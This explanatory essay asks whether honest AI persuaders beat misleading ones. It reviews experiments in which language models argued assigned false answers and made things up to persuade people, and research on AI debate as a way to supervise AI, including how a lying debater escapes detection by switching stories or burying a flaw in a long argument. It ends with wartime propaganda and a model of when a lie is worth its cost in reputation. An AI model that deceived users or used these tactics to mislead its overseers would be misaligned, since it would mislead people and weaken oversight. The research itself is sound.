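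People chose the answer Claude was pushing 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. But people who took the quiz alone got about 70% of the answers right, so many people who were pushed toward the right answer would have chosen it anyway. A fairer measure is how much each persuader raised or lowered the share of correct answers from that baseline.

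| Persuader | Pushing the right answer (percentage points) | Pushing the wrong answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up with partly different questions) | +8.3 | −17.5 |
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |

By this measure, the models lowered accuracy more when they argued for wrong answers than they raised it when they argued for right ones. However, accuracy that starts at 70% can rise by only 30 points but fall by 70. On balance, Claude corrected about 41 of every 100 answers that would have been wrong, and turned about 22 of every 100 that would have been right into wrong ones. By that count, it was almost twice as persuasive when it argued for the truth.

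Both calculations are correct. They differ because many people who would have answered correctly already knew the answer and were hard to persuade, while many who would have answered wrongly were guessing. The quiz therefore can't separate how persuasive a true argument is from how much the listener already knew. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend questions that people get right about half the time.

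Jones and colleagues wrote 30 such questions, each a puzzle with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Students got 49% of the puzzles right. Participants answered each puzzle and rated their confidence, then discussed five of them with an adviser that was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. On the final puzzle, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and in three of the four experiments it was right about half the time.

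In the first two experiments, the final puzzle was one the participant had been least sure about. GPT-4.5 changed most people's answers, but no more often when it argued for the correct answer. In the first experiment, it persuaded 82% of people to accept a false answer and 76% to accept a true one, a difference that could be due to chance.

True arguments persuaded better than false ones when people started out confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's earlier record couldn't affect the comparison, and estimated how often models would persuade people at different levels of initial confidence. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the estimated success rates of true and false arguments differed by about 1 percentage point. At 90% confidence, the rate was 17 points higher for true arguments.

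Nearly all of that difference came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's chance of talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong, the same increase in confidence lowered the model's chance of correcting them only from 83% to 77%. Confidence seems to have protected correct answers more than wrong ones, perhaps because people who were right for good reasons could test the model's argument against those reasons.

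Few people could benefit. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. So they were both confident and correct about roughly one puzzle in nine. People also tend to consult a chatbot about things they don't already know.

### Conversation and the difficulty of lying

The truth advantage also seems to depend on conversation. In the third experiment, some participants talked with the model, while others saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Among people who weren't told afterwards whether they were right, conversation persuaded 81% when the model argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. With the one-line message, the figures were 25% for true answers and 32% for false ones. The false answers were therefore not implausible in themselves, and the model's attempt to defend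 them revealed that they were false. These figures come from the first four puzzles, where a model that was right on one puzzle was right on all of them, so some of the gap could reflect its record. The comparison also doesn't establish how persuasive a leaflet or an article would be, because either can give reasons and the one-line message gave none.

In the fourth experiment, human advisers were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth, changing people's answers 65% of the time, compared with 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Models may still persuade better with the truth, as humans did. The truth helped humans more than it helped GPT-5, but that gap could be due to chance. When Jones and colleagues pooled the suitable conversations from all four experiments, models succeeded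 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones.

Human advisers had particular trouble defending false answers that they had not chosen themselves. When they had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. Human advisers also made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

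Some of the models' truth advantage arose because they sometimes stopped defending false answers. Models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. Almost half of these concessions came from one puzzle, which asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, and models that had to argue for day five conceded 54% of the time. When conversations with concessions are excluded, the pooled truth advantage shrinks slightly and could just about be due to chance, but the stronger advantage among confident people remains.

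Similarly, the truth-constrained GPT-4o tried to promote a conspiracy theory but ended up arguing against it. In both cases, the true claim had an advantage because the model failed to keep defending the false one, not because the listener recognized that it was false. A propagandist can remove this source of advantage by choosing a more obedient model. On the same set of puzzles, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer, while GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations.

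### When nobody says who was right

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they may need to be told when it was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth puzzle, an adviser that had been right on all four earlier puzzles persuaded 95% of people, and one that had been wrong on all four persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

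The third experiment made persuasion harder. The final puzzle was the one each participant had been most confident about among those they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned whether each participant learned the correct answers. This table shows how often people who talked with the adviser gave up their correct answer.

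| Adviser's record on the first four puzzles | Participants learned the correct answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that people preferred the bad adviser. But an adviser that had been wrong every time still talked almost half of them out of something they knew.

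People had resisted many of the adviser's false claims on the earlier puzzles, but this didn't make them more suspicious at the end. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide the adviser was unreliable. Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first puzzle, before it had any track record.

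People sometimes followed a bad adviser even after recognising that it was bad. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still followed it on the last puzzle. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

The quiz results are somewhat more hopeful. Claude's success in persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers didn't clearly change. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These people later followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of them may have been stubborn, but stubbornness is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the same test showed no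 drop for people with human partners.

These results are not fully consistent. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, while Jones and colleagues did not. People who will lose money by following bad advice have more reason to keep track of whether the advice is good. People in a war can have far more at stake than a quiz payment, but someone who asks a chatbot who shelled a village seldom learns the correct answer within minutes.

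### The kind of claim, and the model's own leaning

Some falsehoods are much harder to defend than others because listeners can easily check them. Anyone can test an answer to the sourdough puzzle by working backwards one day. Listeners can't run a test like that during a chat to check a claim about who fired a missile. Such a claim is closer to the conspiracy theories, where participants had to rely on what the model told them about documents and events.

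The truth might still persuade more easily on conspiracy theories than on other subjects. David Rand told The Wall Street Journal that they are "particularly vulnerable to evidence" because most of them are highly implausible. If so, the models' success in promoting them is striking. Participants' starting beliefs probably affected the results too. Costello and colleagues had recruited believers, who had more room to move towards the truth than away from it. The later experiments admitted only people who were unsure, so they can't show whether a model could convince a firm sceptic.

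The size of the effect also varied by theory. The gap between the effects of arguing for and against was about 39 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but 18 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions. Political affiliation, religion and age were not reliably related to how far people moved.

A model may also argue better for whatever it would have said anyway. Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer to each of their puzzles was also the one the model would have given if simply asked. The apparent advantage for truth could therefore be an advantage for the model's own leaning. There is some evidence against this from the human advisers, who argued for true answers about equally well whether they had got the puzzle right themselves (55%) or wrong (57%). There is no such comparison for models.

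The distinction could matter a great deal in a war, though it hardly matters for a physics puzzle. When users asked Grok about the footage from Minab, it answered that the footage came from Peshawar. An instruction to be truthful would not have corrected that error, and might have led Grok to argue more forcefully for Peshawar. A truth-constrained model can favour the truth only if its training or sources have given it the right answer, which they may not have done in the first hours after a strike.

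## What happens when honest and misleading persuaders compete?

An honest persuader tends to do better than a misleading one when the listener hears both, wants the right answer, and can check some of the evidence. Experiments with human judges support this, although some of the gains are small. In wars, however, the same listener rarely hears both sides.

Experiments with one persuader can't show what happens when two compete. Suppose a truthful model and a lying model each shift people's opinions by 10 points, in opposite directions, when people hear only one of them. Someone who hears both might end up where they started, or either model might persuade them by discrediting the other.

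### Two AI systems and a judge

Most of the evidence comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two systems argue before a human judge, who picks a winner. Since one system wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to point out the other's errors. The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

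"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a photograph of a cat that both debaters can see but the judge can't. The honest debater says it shows a cat and draws a small rectangle with the cat's green eye at its centre. The liar claims the animal is a dog, so he has to say the green is a blade of grass. She answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. He then has to invent a reason why it doesn't, and the dispute keeps narrowing until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, and she wins by revealing that one.

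The same approach can settle disputes far too large for the judge to examine. Suppose a government says that exactly 600 of the 1,024 people who died in a battle were soldiers, and its opponent says this is false. The government must say how many of the 600 are in each half of the list. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to be split next. After ten rounds only one name is left, and the judge only has to check whether that person was a soldier. Irving and colleagues, who illustrate this argument with prime numbers, show that, in theory, perfect debaters could lead a judge who can make only quick checks to the right answer on a huge class of problems, known as PSPACE. A single persuader could establish only answers whose proof the judge can check directly.

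The liar in these examples has to answer every challenge and can't change his story, but nobody can hold a propagandist to yesterday's explanation. Being able to change the story helped the liar in a small test. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and they made their case by revealing six pixels to an image classifier. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to commit to one false answer at the start, but only 74.4% when it could switch.

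### Judges who couldn't see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judges were people who had not read the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked a quote as verified only if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

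The table shows how often human judges were right in this experiment and in two later ones described below. The first figure in each pair is their accuracy without help.

| Experiment | With one adviser | With two opposed debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (unseen stories) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues (claims about COVID-19) | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues (science and technology) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

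Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and use the one that a second model rated highest. With AI judges, this made debates more accurate but made single advisers, who had no opponent to answer them, more misleading.

The verified quotes probably gave honest debaters much of their advantage. Without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to know. Wars have few equivalents to these quotes, though satellite images and footage that investigators can match to a location come close. When human judges still chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

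Debate helped much less when the judge already had all the evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading. On all nine, judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser, but the adviser was wrong half the time, which the researchers note made it easy to beat. Compared with answering alone, judges clearly gained from debate only on reading tasks where they couldn't see the text. On the other tasks the gain was small or absent.

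When a single adviser chose its own answer, the judges believed it as readily when it was honestly mistaken as when it was right. With an opponent present, they followed the wrong choices much less often. An opponent that gave the right location might therefore have limited the damage from Grok's error about Minab.

Short debates may not help judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which people debated for only one or two turns, and the judges became no more accurate.

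### What happened to people's existing beliefs

Khan's judges had no personal stake in the stories they were judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical, and had them judge claims after questioning either one GPT-4o adviser or two opposed ones, all able to cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so scepticism didn't stop people from learning from it.

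In the mainstream group, adding an opponent helped mainly by keeping people who started with the right answer from switching to a wrong one. Of the judgments that were right at the start, about 36% were wrong after a session with one adviser, compared with about 13% after a debate. Of those that were wrong at the start, about 42% were right after one adviser and 43% after a debate.

Competition restrains misleading persuaders, but it also makes honest ones less persuasive than they would be unopposed. When mainstream participants were wrong and a single adviser was right, the adviser corrected 78% of their answers, compared with 43% in debates. The 78% comes from only 40 sessions, but the gap is large.

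In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Neither copy had a source text that the judge lacked. Across the experiments, 507 people each judged one exchange. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate but didn't improve after a conversation with one adviser.

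The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group happened to start below 50%, the score expected from guessing. People who just swapped one guess for another would have moved the score up towards 50%. The final score of 58% is better than chance, but about two people in five still got the wrong answer. Among people who rated their confidence afterwards as at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right.

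Pooling judgments by voting after a debate raised groups from 43% to 63%, but discussion before the vote added nothing. In a related test with AI judges, panels of seven copies of one model tended to follow their majority, and members who held the correct minority view gave it up about twice as often as members who held a wrong one (17% against 9%). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. This test can't show whether human audiences behave similarly, but if they do, true accounts would be less persuasive in a country where nearly everyone has heard the same version of events.

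Letting an AI assistant decide is not a reliable substitute. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

In the experiments by Khan, Rahman and Carro, people heard from two opposed language models, but their task was to find the right answer, and the researchers decided which model would defend it. Xu, Feng and Lee (2026) studied opinions instead, and found that a chatbot shifted people's views more when it consistently opposed their arguments. Their 83 participants didn't see two chatbots argue against each other, though. No published experiment seems to have tested a model that must tell the truth against one that is free to lie, with an audience that has a political stake in the outcome.

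### Rival messages heard on different days

People in a war usually hear the two sides separately, a situation political scientists have studied with ordinary written messages. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested rival frames, which present an issue by stressing one consideration over others. For example, an extremist group's rally can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition changed the effect of frames without eliminating it.

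A frame counted as strong if people found it convincing, whether or not it was accurate, so this result is less encouraging for honest persuaders than it sounds. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), by the same researchers, tested competing messages separated by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The first message's effect lasted longer among people who had thought carefully about it.

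An honest side can also warn people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they encounter it, which is called prebunking. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short YouTube advertisements about such techniques, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising them. Prebunking a particular lie requires knowing about it in advance. American officials tried this in February 2022, when they announced that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. They released no evidence, so the warning relied on people trusting them.

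For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is a warning about the chatbot itself. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them, and how, reduced its persuasive effect by 6.83 points compared with telling them only that it was an AI. People who saw the warning argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

Such a warning could reduce an honest chatbot's persuasiveness just as much, though one study suggests otherwise. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model used evidence to argue people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them that the model would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, but it could have been as large as 6, and the study used a different warning. This is too little evidence to conclude that warnings weaken honest arguments less than dishonest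 ones.

Corrections also have to continue for as long as the lies do. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with a model made people believe false stories less but gave them no lasting skill at spotting new ones.

### The cost of refutation

A lie usually takes less time to tell than to disprove. With the information prompt, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made nine or ten false claims per conversation. If a human fact-checker needs 15 minutes for each, checking them all takes more than two hours. In that time, the operator can run thousands of other conversations, each with different false claims.

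In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, the honest side has to refute only one of the liar's claims, and the judge should then rule against the liar. The honest side can choose the claim that is easiest to disprove and ignore the rest. They worry that people won't judge this way, and that a listener who found one point emotionally convincing may go on believing it after a different point has been refuted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped the rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, partly because judges can't always tell whether a debater lied.

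*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater can't work out where the mistake is. If one of 50 linked steps is false and there is time to examine only one, a debater who picks at random has a 2% chance of finding it. A long technical case that a missile could not have come from a certain direction might work like this. Its opponents may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to tell a listener why.

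Corrections can at least be shortened without losing much of their effect. In *Just the Facts*, a model told to be as brief as possible used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, but it reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as the longer version did. A model that was not allowed to use facts or counterarguments did much worse, so the words that are cut have to be padding.

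AI can also do the checking, as it did in the British experiments, and deliver the correction, as GPT-4o did after the conspiracy conversations. Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle when three conditions hold:

- Reliable evidence is already available, which it may not be in the first hours after a strike.
- The checker can see the claim, which is easy with a public post but not with a private chat.
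- The person who heard the lie also gets the correction, and believes it.

Faster models help with none of these. They also help the other side to write replies to the correction.

### How war departs from a fair debate

In the experiments, both sides have equal time, write for the same person and usually run on the same model. But a government at war can keep most of its citizens from seeing its opponent's reply, as Iran's government could during the 2026 internet blackout.

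Speaking first does not always help. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second, and in Chong and Druckman's results the later message also had the advantage. A false first report therefore gains most when people act on it or pass it on before the reply arrives.

People can also reject a correct reply because they distrust its source, as those Iranians who believed neither side in June 2025 might have done. A judge who has never met either debater doesn't have this problem.

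One side may also have a better model than the other. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the concern that persuasive power could go to whoever controls the largest models. Size made only a modest difference in their experiments, though, and a gap in how many people each side reaches can easily matter more.

Suppose an honest campaign reaches 10% of the population and moves those people 10 points towards the truth, while a misleading one reaches 60% and moves them 6 points away from it. Suppose also that the campaigns reach people independently of each other, and that the misleading one has no effect on anyone who hears both.

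| What people hear | Share of population | Shift towards the truth | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither campaign | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the honest one | 4% | +10 | +0.40 |
| Only the misleading one | 54% | −6 | −3.24 |
| Both | 6% | +10 | +0.60 |
| Everyone | 100% | | −2.24 |

The honest side has the better argument and wins whenever people hear both sides, but only 6% of people do, so the population moves 2.24 points away from the truth. If the honest campaign's effect doubled to 20 points, the population would still move 1.24 points away. Tripling the campaign's reach to 30% would instead move the population 0.48 points toward the truth. This doesn't contradict Chong and Druckman, because their finding was about repeating a message to people who also hear the other side, and most people in this example don't hear both.

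Reach is a particular weakness of chatbots. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers built a chatbot platform, let 3,160 people use it normally for four weeks, and then had it covertly try to change their views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert model had few chances to persuade anyone because the subject rarely came up.

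People under bombardment surely ask about the war more often than Americans ask about basic income, so a wartime chatbot would have more chances to persuade. But it could still only reach people who chose to talk to it. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that traditional campaign methods currently scale better than chatbots, despite their higher cost. An honest government with a good chatbot could therefore persuade fewer people than a dishonest one with a popular television channel.

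## Does a reputation for honesty pay over a long war?

A reputation for honesty is most useful to a source that people can recognise and that will still need their trust months later. The BBC spent years building one among listeners in Nazi Germany. But a deceiver can also build one, by telling the truth until it has a lie worth risking that reputation for. Britain ran radio stations that did this during the same war.

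### Reporting defeats to the enemy

The BBC began broadcasting in German in September 1938. A. P. Ryan handled its dealings with the government's propaganda department. *Let the Truth Be Told* (Mansell, 1982) describes how he argued in March 1940 that the news had to be true and also sound true. He thought that if Britain copied Nazi radio, Germans would see no reason to prefer one to the other.

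The service was still propaganda. In February 1940 the government directed it to encourage defeatism and play on fears of air raids, food shortages and heavy casualties. But it reported British defeats as well as German ones. In January 1942, with Singapore in danger, the commentator Lindley Fraser said on air that many people in Britain were unhappy with the country's strategy in the Far East. A German prisoner of war who heard the broadcast thought, "If they can admit a catastrophe so openly, they must be terribly strong."

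German listeners could also check some of what they heard, because the service read out the names of German prisoners in British hands. One family had arranged a requiem mass for a soldier reported killed in action. Shortly before the mass, they heard on the BBC that he was alive. Cancelling would have meant admitting that they had listened to a foreign station, which was a crime, so they went to the church anyway. Nobody else came, apparently because the other mourners had heard the same news and believed it.

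Ivone Kirkpatrick, who ran the BBC's European services, warned that the effect would be "deplorable" if people who listened in more than one language noticed that one service had left out an item to suit some government.

Nazi leaders made his job easier by promising too much. Hitler had said that 1941 would bring final victory, so the German Service counted down the days left in the year. In October 1941 Hitler's press chief, Otto Dietrich, announced that the Soviet Union was finished militarily. Most Germans fought on for another three and a half years, so the American correspondent Howard K. Smith went too far when he wrote that German propaganda destroyed its own power to mould opinion that day.

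The BBC also had lapses. Seul (2015), in *'Plain, unvarnished news'?*, finds that British propaganda to Germany departed from its principle of truthfulness during the Norwegian campaign of April 1940, and that the German Service's credibility suffered significantly but temporarily. At home, according to the University of Kent, reports by the survey organisation Mass Observation recorded soaring distrust of British news after wildly optimistic coverage of the campaign. Hugh Carleton Greene, who ran the German Service from 1941, later admitted to one deliberate exaggeration. When news came of the plot to kill Hitler in July 1944, he announced that civil war had broken out in Germany, hoping that others would join in.

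A reputation for accuracy gives a source less reason to avoid leaving things out than to avoid lying, because listeners rarely notice what they haven't heard. The Times of Israel's *'It wasn't the BBC's job to warn the Jews'* describes a "strategic silence" about the Holocaust in the BBC's Hungarian broadcasts. The silence ended only weeks before the Nazis and the Hungarian authorities began murdering nearly half a million Hungarian Jews.

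### How many people listened, and what they believed

The German propaganda ministry reportedly put the BBC's German audience at about one million at the end of 1940. Fraser put it at 10 to 15 million a day in 1944, but he was estimating the audience for his own programmes. University of Exeter's *BBC broadcast information about Britain's military setbacks to win hearts and minds* says nobody can know the true number. Prisoners of war said the programmes were popular, but they had reasons to please their captors. The Nazi authorities provided better evidence by jamming the broadcasts, publicising long prison sentences for listening and issuing point-by-point denials of BBC news.

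It's harder to show that honesty drew the BBC's German audience. Listening grew from the autumn of 1941, when the promised victory over the Soviet Union did not come, and grew again as Allied armies approached. Germans who had stopped believing their own news might have turned to any foreign station. Mansell thinks the BBC's early honesty laid the foundations for later trust, but that its efforts would have had little effect if the Allies had not started winning.

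People who trusted the news did not always take the advice that came with it. The novelist Thomas Mann broadcast monthly appeals to Germans to get rid of Hitler, with no effect. In France, where most listeners wanted the Allies to win, Charles de Gaulle's call to stay indoors for an hour on New Year's Day 1941 seems to have had little success, but his call for street demonstrations in July 1942 brought a massive response.

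### Accurate news from a false source

Sefton Delmer, a British journalist born in Berlin, ran stations that pretended to be German. The first, in 1941, featured "Der Chef", supposedly a Prussian officer who was loyal to Hitler but despised the Nazi party. Delmer later wrote, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that the audience would have "shrunk to zero" if listeners had seen where he was recording.

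Delmer's later stations depended more on accuracy. Soldatensender Calais posed as a station for German troops and mixed jazz with news. The UK government's *Aspidistra* (2019), named after the station's giant transmitter, explains that the station used information from spy networks to keep its news as accurate as possible so that listeners would trust it. Delmer's formula for his staff was "cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt", where cover was ordinary news and music and dirt was anything that might harm German morale.

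In a paper for a military history society, Rowen (2003) reports that about 90% of the airtime on Delmer's station for submarine crews was straight German news. Much of it came from a German news agency's teleprinter that was still running in London. Delmer told his staff to "never lie by accident".

After the Normandy landings, as German field communications broke down, some commanders used Soldatensender Calais to update their maps. By Rowen's account, its battle reports were accurate 99 times out of 100, and the hundredth was a trap. That ratio is surely a figure of speech, but it describes the strategy well.

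Hiding the source may have mattered less than Delmer thought. The German authorities soon worked out that the submarine station was British but couldn't stop sailors from listening. A false German identity helped even listeners who saw through it, because they could claim to have been fooled if they were caught.

There is little evidence of what the stations achieved. Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, wrote in November 1943 that Soldatensender Calais "does a very clever job of propaganda", and about ten weeks later a German general warned his officers about it. Both men were worried, but neither had measured the station's effect. British officials destroyed almost all the records and dropped a survey planned for May 1945.

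In the last weeks of the war the British went further and broke into German stations' frequencies. On 9 April 1945 they urged civilians to move to seven zones supposedly safe from bombing. German radio warned listeners about fake instructions, so the British began opening their fake broadcasts with the same warning. They were using up German radio's credibility rather than their own, and the war had a month left.

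### Goebbels and Ellul on facts

Goebbels also thought that propagandists should mostly tell the truth, though only because it worked. Doob (1950), in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, reconstructed his working rules from some 6,800 pages of diary covering 1942 and 1943. Doob, a psychologist who had worked on American wartime propaganda, accepted a rule only if at least six separate passages implied it. Several concern truth and credibility:

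- Tell the truth as often as possible, because the enemy or events may expose a lie.
- Lie when nobody can disprove it. To make Italians leave areas that the Allies held, Goebbels broadcast that the Allies would conscript every man of military age.
- Hold back a truth that people won't believe. Germans thought General Rommel was still in Africa as the campaign there collapsed, and Goebbels feared that nobody would believe he had already left.
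- Announce bad news before the enemy does. Goebbels admitted the loss of Kiev as quickly as he could.
- Don't raise hopes that events may dash.
- Hide the source when its name would make the message less believable.

The diary is self-serving, and Goebbels probably expected others to read it. It also comes from a period of mostly German defeats, when events quickly exposed false promises. Doob only spot-checked whether German propaganda followed the diary.

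The rule about truth also applied narrowly. When Goebbels' staff ran short of material for a campaign against Jews, they could use the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a notorious forgery. An army's advance or retreat would soon contradict a false report about a battle, but no such event could contradict a story about a secret conspiracy, least of all in a country whose government controlled the press.

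The French sociologist Jacques Ellul turned this difference into a general theory in *Propaganda* (1962). He argued that modern propaganda works best with accurate facts, because a propagandist can lose his credibility over a false one. In his account, the lies belong in claims about what the facts mean and what each side intends, which nobody can check. A government can give the correct number of tanks on its border and lie about why they are there.

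If Ellul is right, a reputation for accuracy restrains only part of what a propagandist does, and may even help with the rest. People who have found a source's figures reliable may also trust its account of the enemy's motives. A language model that is limited to true statements but uses them to mislead would benefit in the same way.

### When a lie is worth the reputation

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who depends on an informant without knowing the informant's motives. The informant may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the listener to make bad decisions. An enemy can do damage only while the listener trusts him. He therefore tells the truth when little is at stake, even though this helps the listener, and saves his lie until the stakes are high enough. He loses his influence once the listener discovers the lie.

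A true report therefore earns trust only if a dishonest station might have lied. Suppose a listener gives an enemy station a 50% chance of being honest. If an honest station would always report a certain defeat and a dishonest one would hide it nine times out of ten, admitting the defeat raises that chance to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. Correct football results leave it at 50%, because a dishonest station would have got them right too. So Fraser's remarks about Singapore could raise trust in the BBC more than weeks of routine accuracy.

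A source deciding whether to lie compares a gain now with losses later. Let *G* be the one-time gain from the lie, and *V* the influence that the source loses in every later period after listeners find out. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the source values each period relative to the one before. The total loss is *dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* + … = *dV*/(1 − *d*). The source gains from lying when *G* is larger than this total.

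With periods of a month and *d* at 0.9, the loss is 9*V*, so a lie has to be worth more than nine months of ordinary influence. The threshold rises to 49 months if *d* is 0.98, which would suit a government that expects to need its audience for years. It falls to one month if *d* is 0.5, which would suit a government that may not survive the next few months. The table keeps *d* at 0.9 and varies the circumstances.

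| Situation | The lie pays if it is worth more than |
|---|---|
| Named source, open-ended war, listeners find out before the next month | 9.0 months of influence |
| The same, but the source needs its audience for only three more months | 2.4 months |
| The same as the first row, but listeners find out a year later | 2.5 months |
| A hidden sponsor, with a one-in-ten chance that anyone traces the lie | 0.9 months |
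| A disposable persona that the operator can replace after a month | 0.9 months |

A short war makes lying more attractive, unless the source wants something from the same audience afterwards, as the BBC did. Its standing in Germany outlasted the war and helped it to shape German broadcasting under the occupation.

A fixed end date also weakens the incentive to be honest. On the last day a dishonest source has no reason to protect its reputation, so listeners shouldn't believe it. Since it won't be believed on the last day anyway, it has no reason to protect its reputation the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty about a player's motives is enough to break this chain of reasoning. If listeners think the source might be honest, even a dishonest one has a reason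 to tell the truth for a while.

Language models mainly affect the last row of the table. A model can write a new persona's biography and months of old posts in an afternoon, so an operator can quickly replace a persona that is exposed. Followers are harder to replace, so by this reasoning the operator of a persona with a large audience of its own should protect it by lying less often and choosing the occasion more carefully.

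### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

The United States ran a hidden campaign of this kind during the COVID-19 pandemic, from the spring of 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 accounts on X that impersonated Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Other fake accounts told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac denied using pig products.

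A senior officer told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior State Department officials had objected to the campaign, and one former diplomat recalled that relations with Manila were "hanging from a thread". A secret 2019 order let the military overrule them. Any gains would go to the commanders, but diplomats would have to deal with the loss of trust.

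In the summer of 2020, Facebook told the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily identified the fake accounts. The public didn't learn of the anti-vaccine campaign until June 2024, about three years after it ended. Later that month, according to Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), the Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy. But a Pentagon spokesman said an initial review had found that the military wasn't responsible for the particular posts in the investigation. He declined to say whether contractors were.

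The harm to people's health is unknown. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. Only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated in June 2021, but a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccines years earlier.

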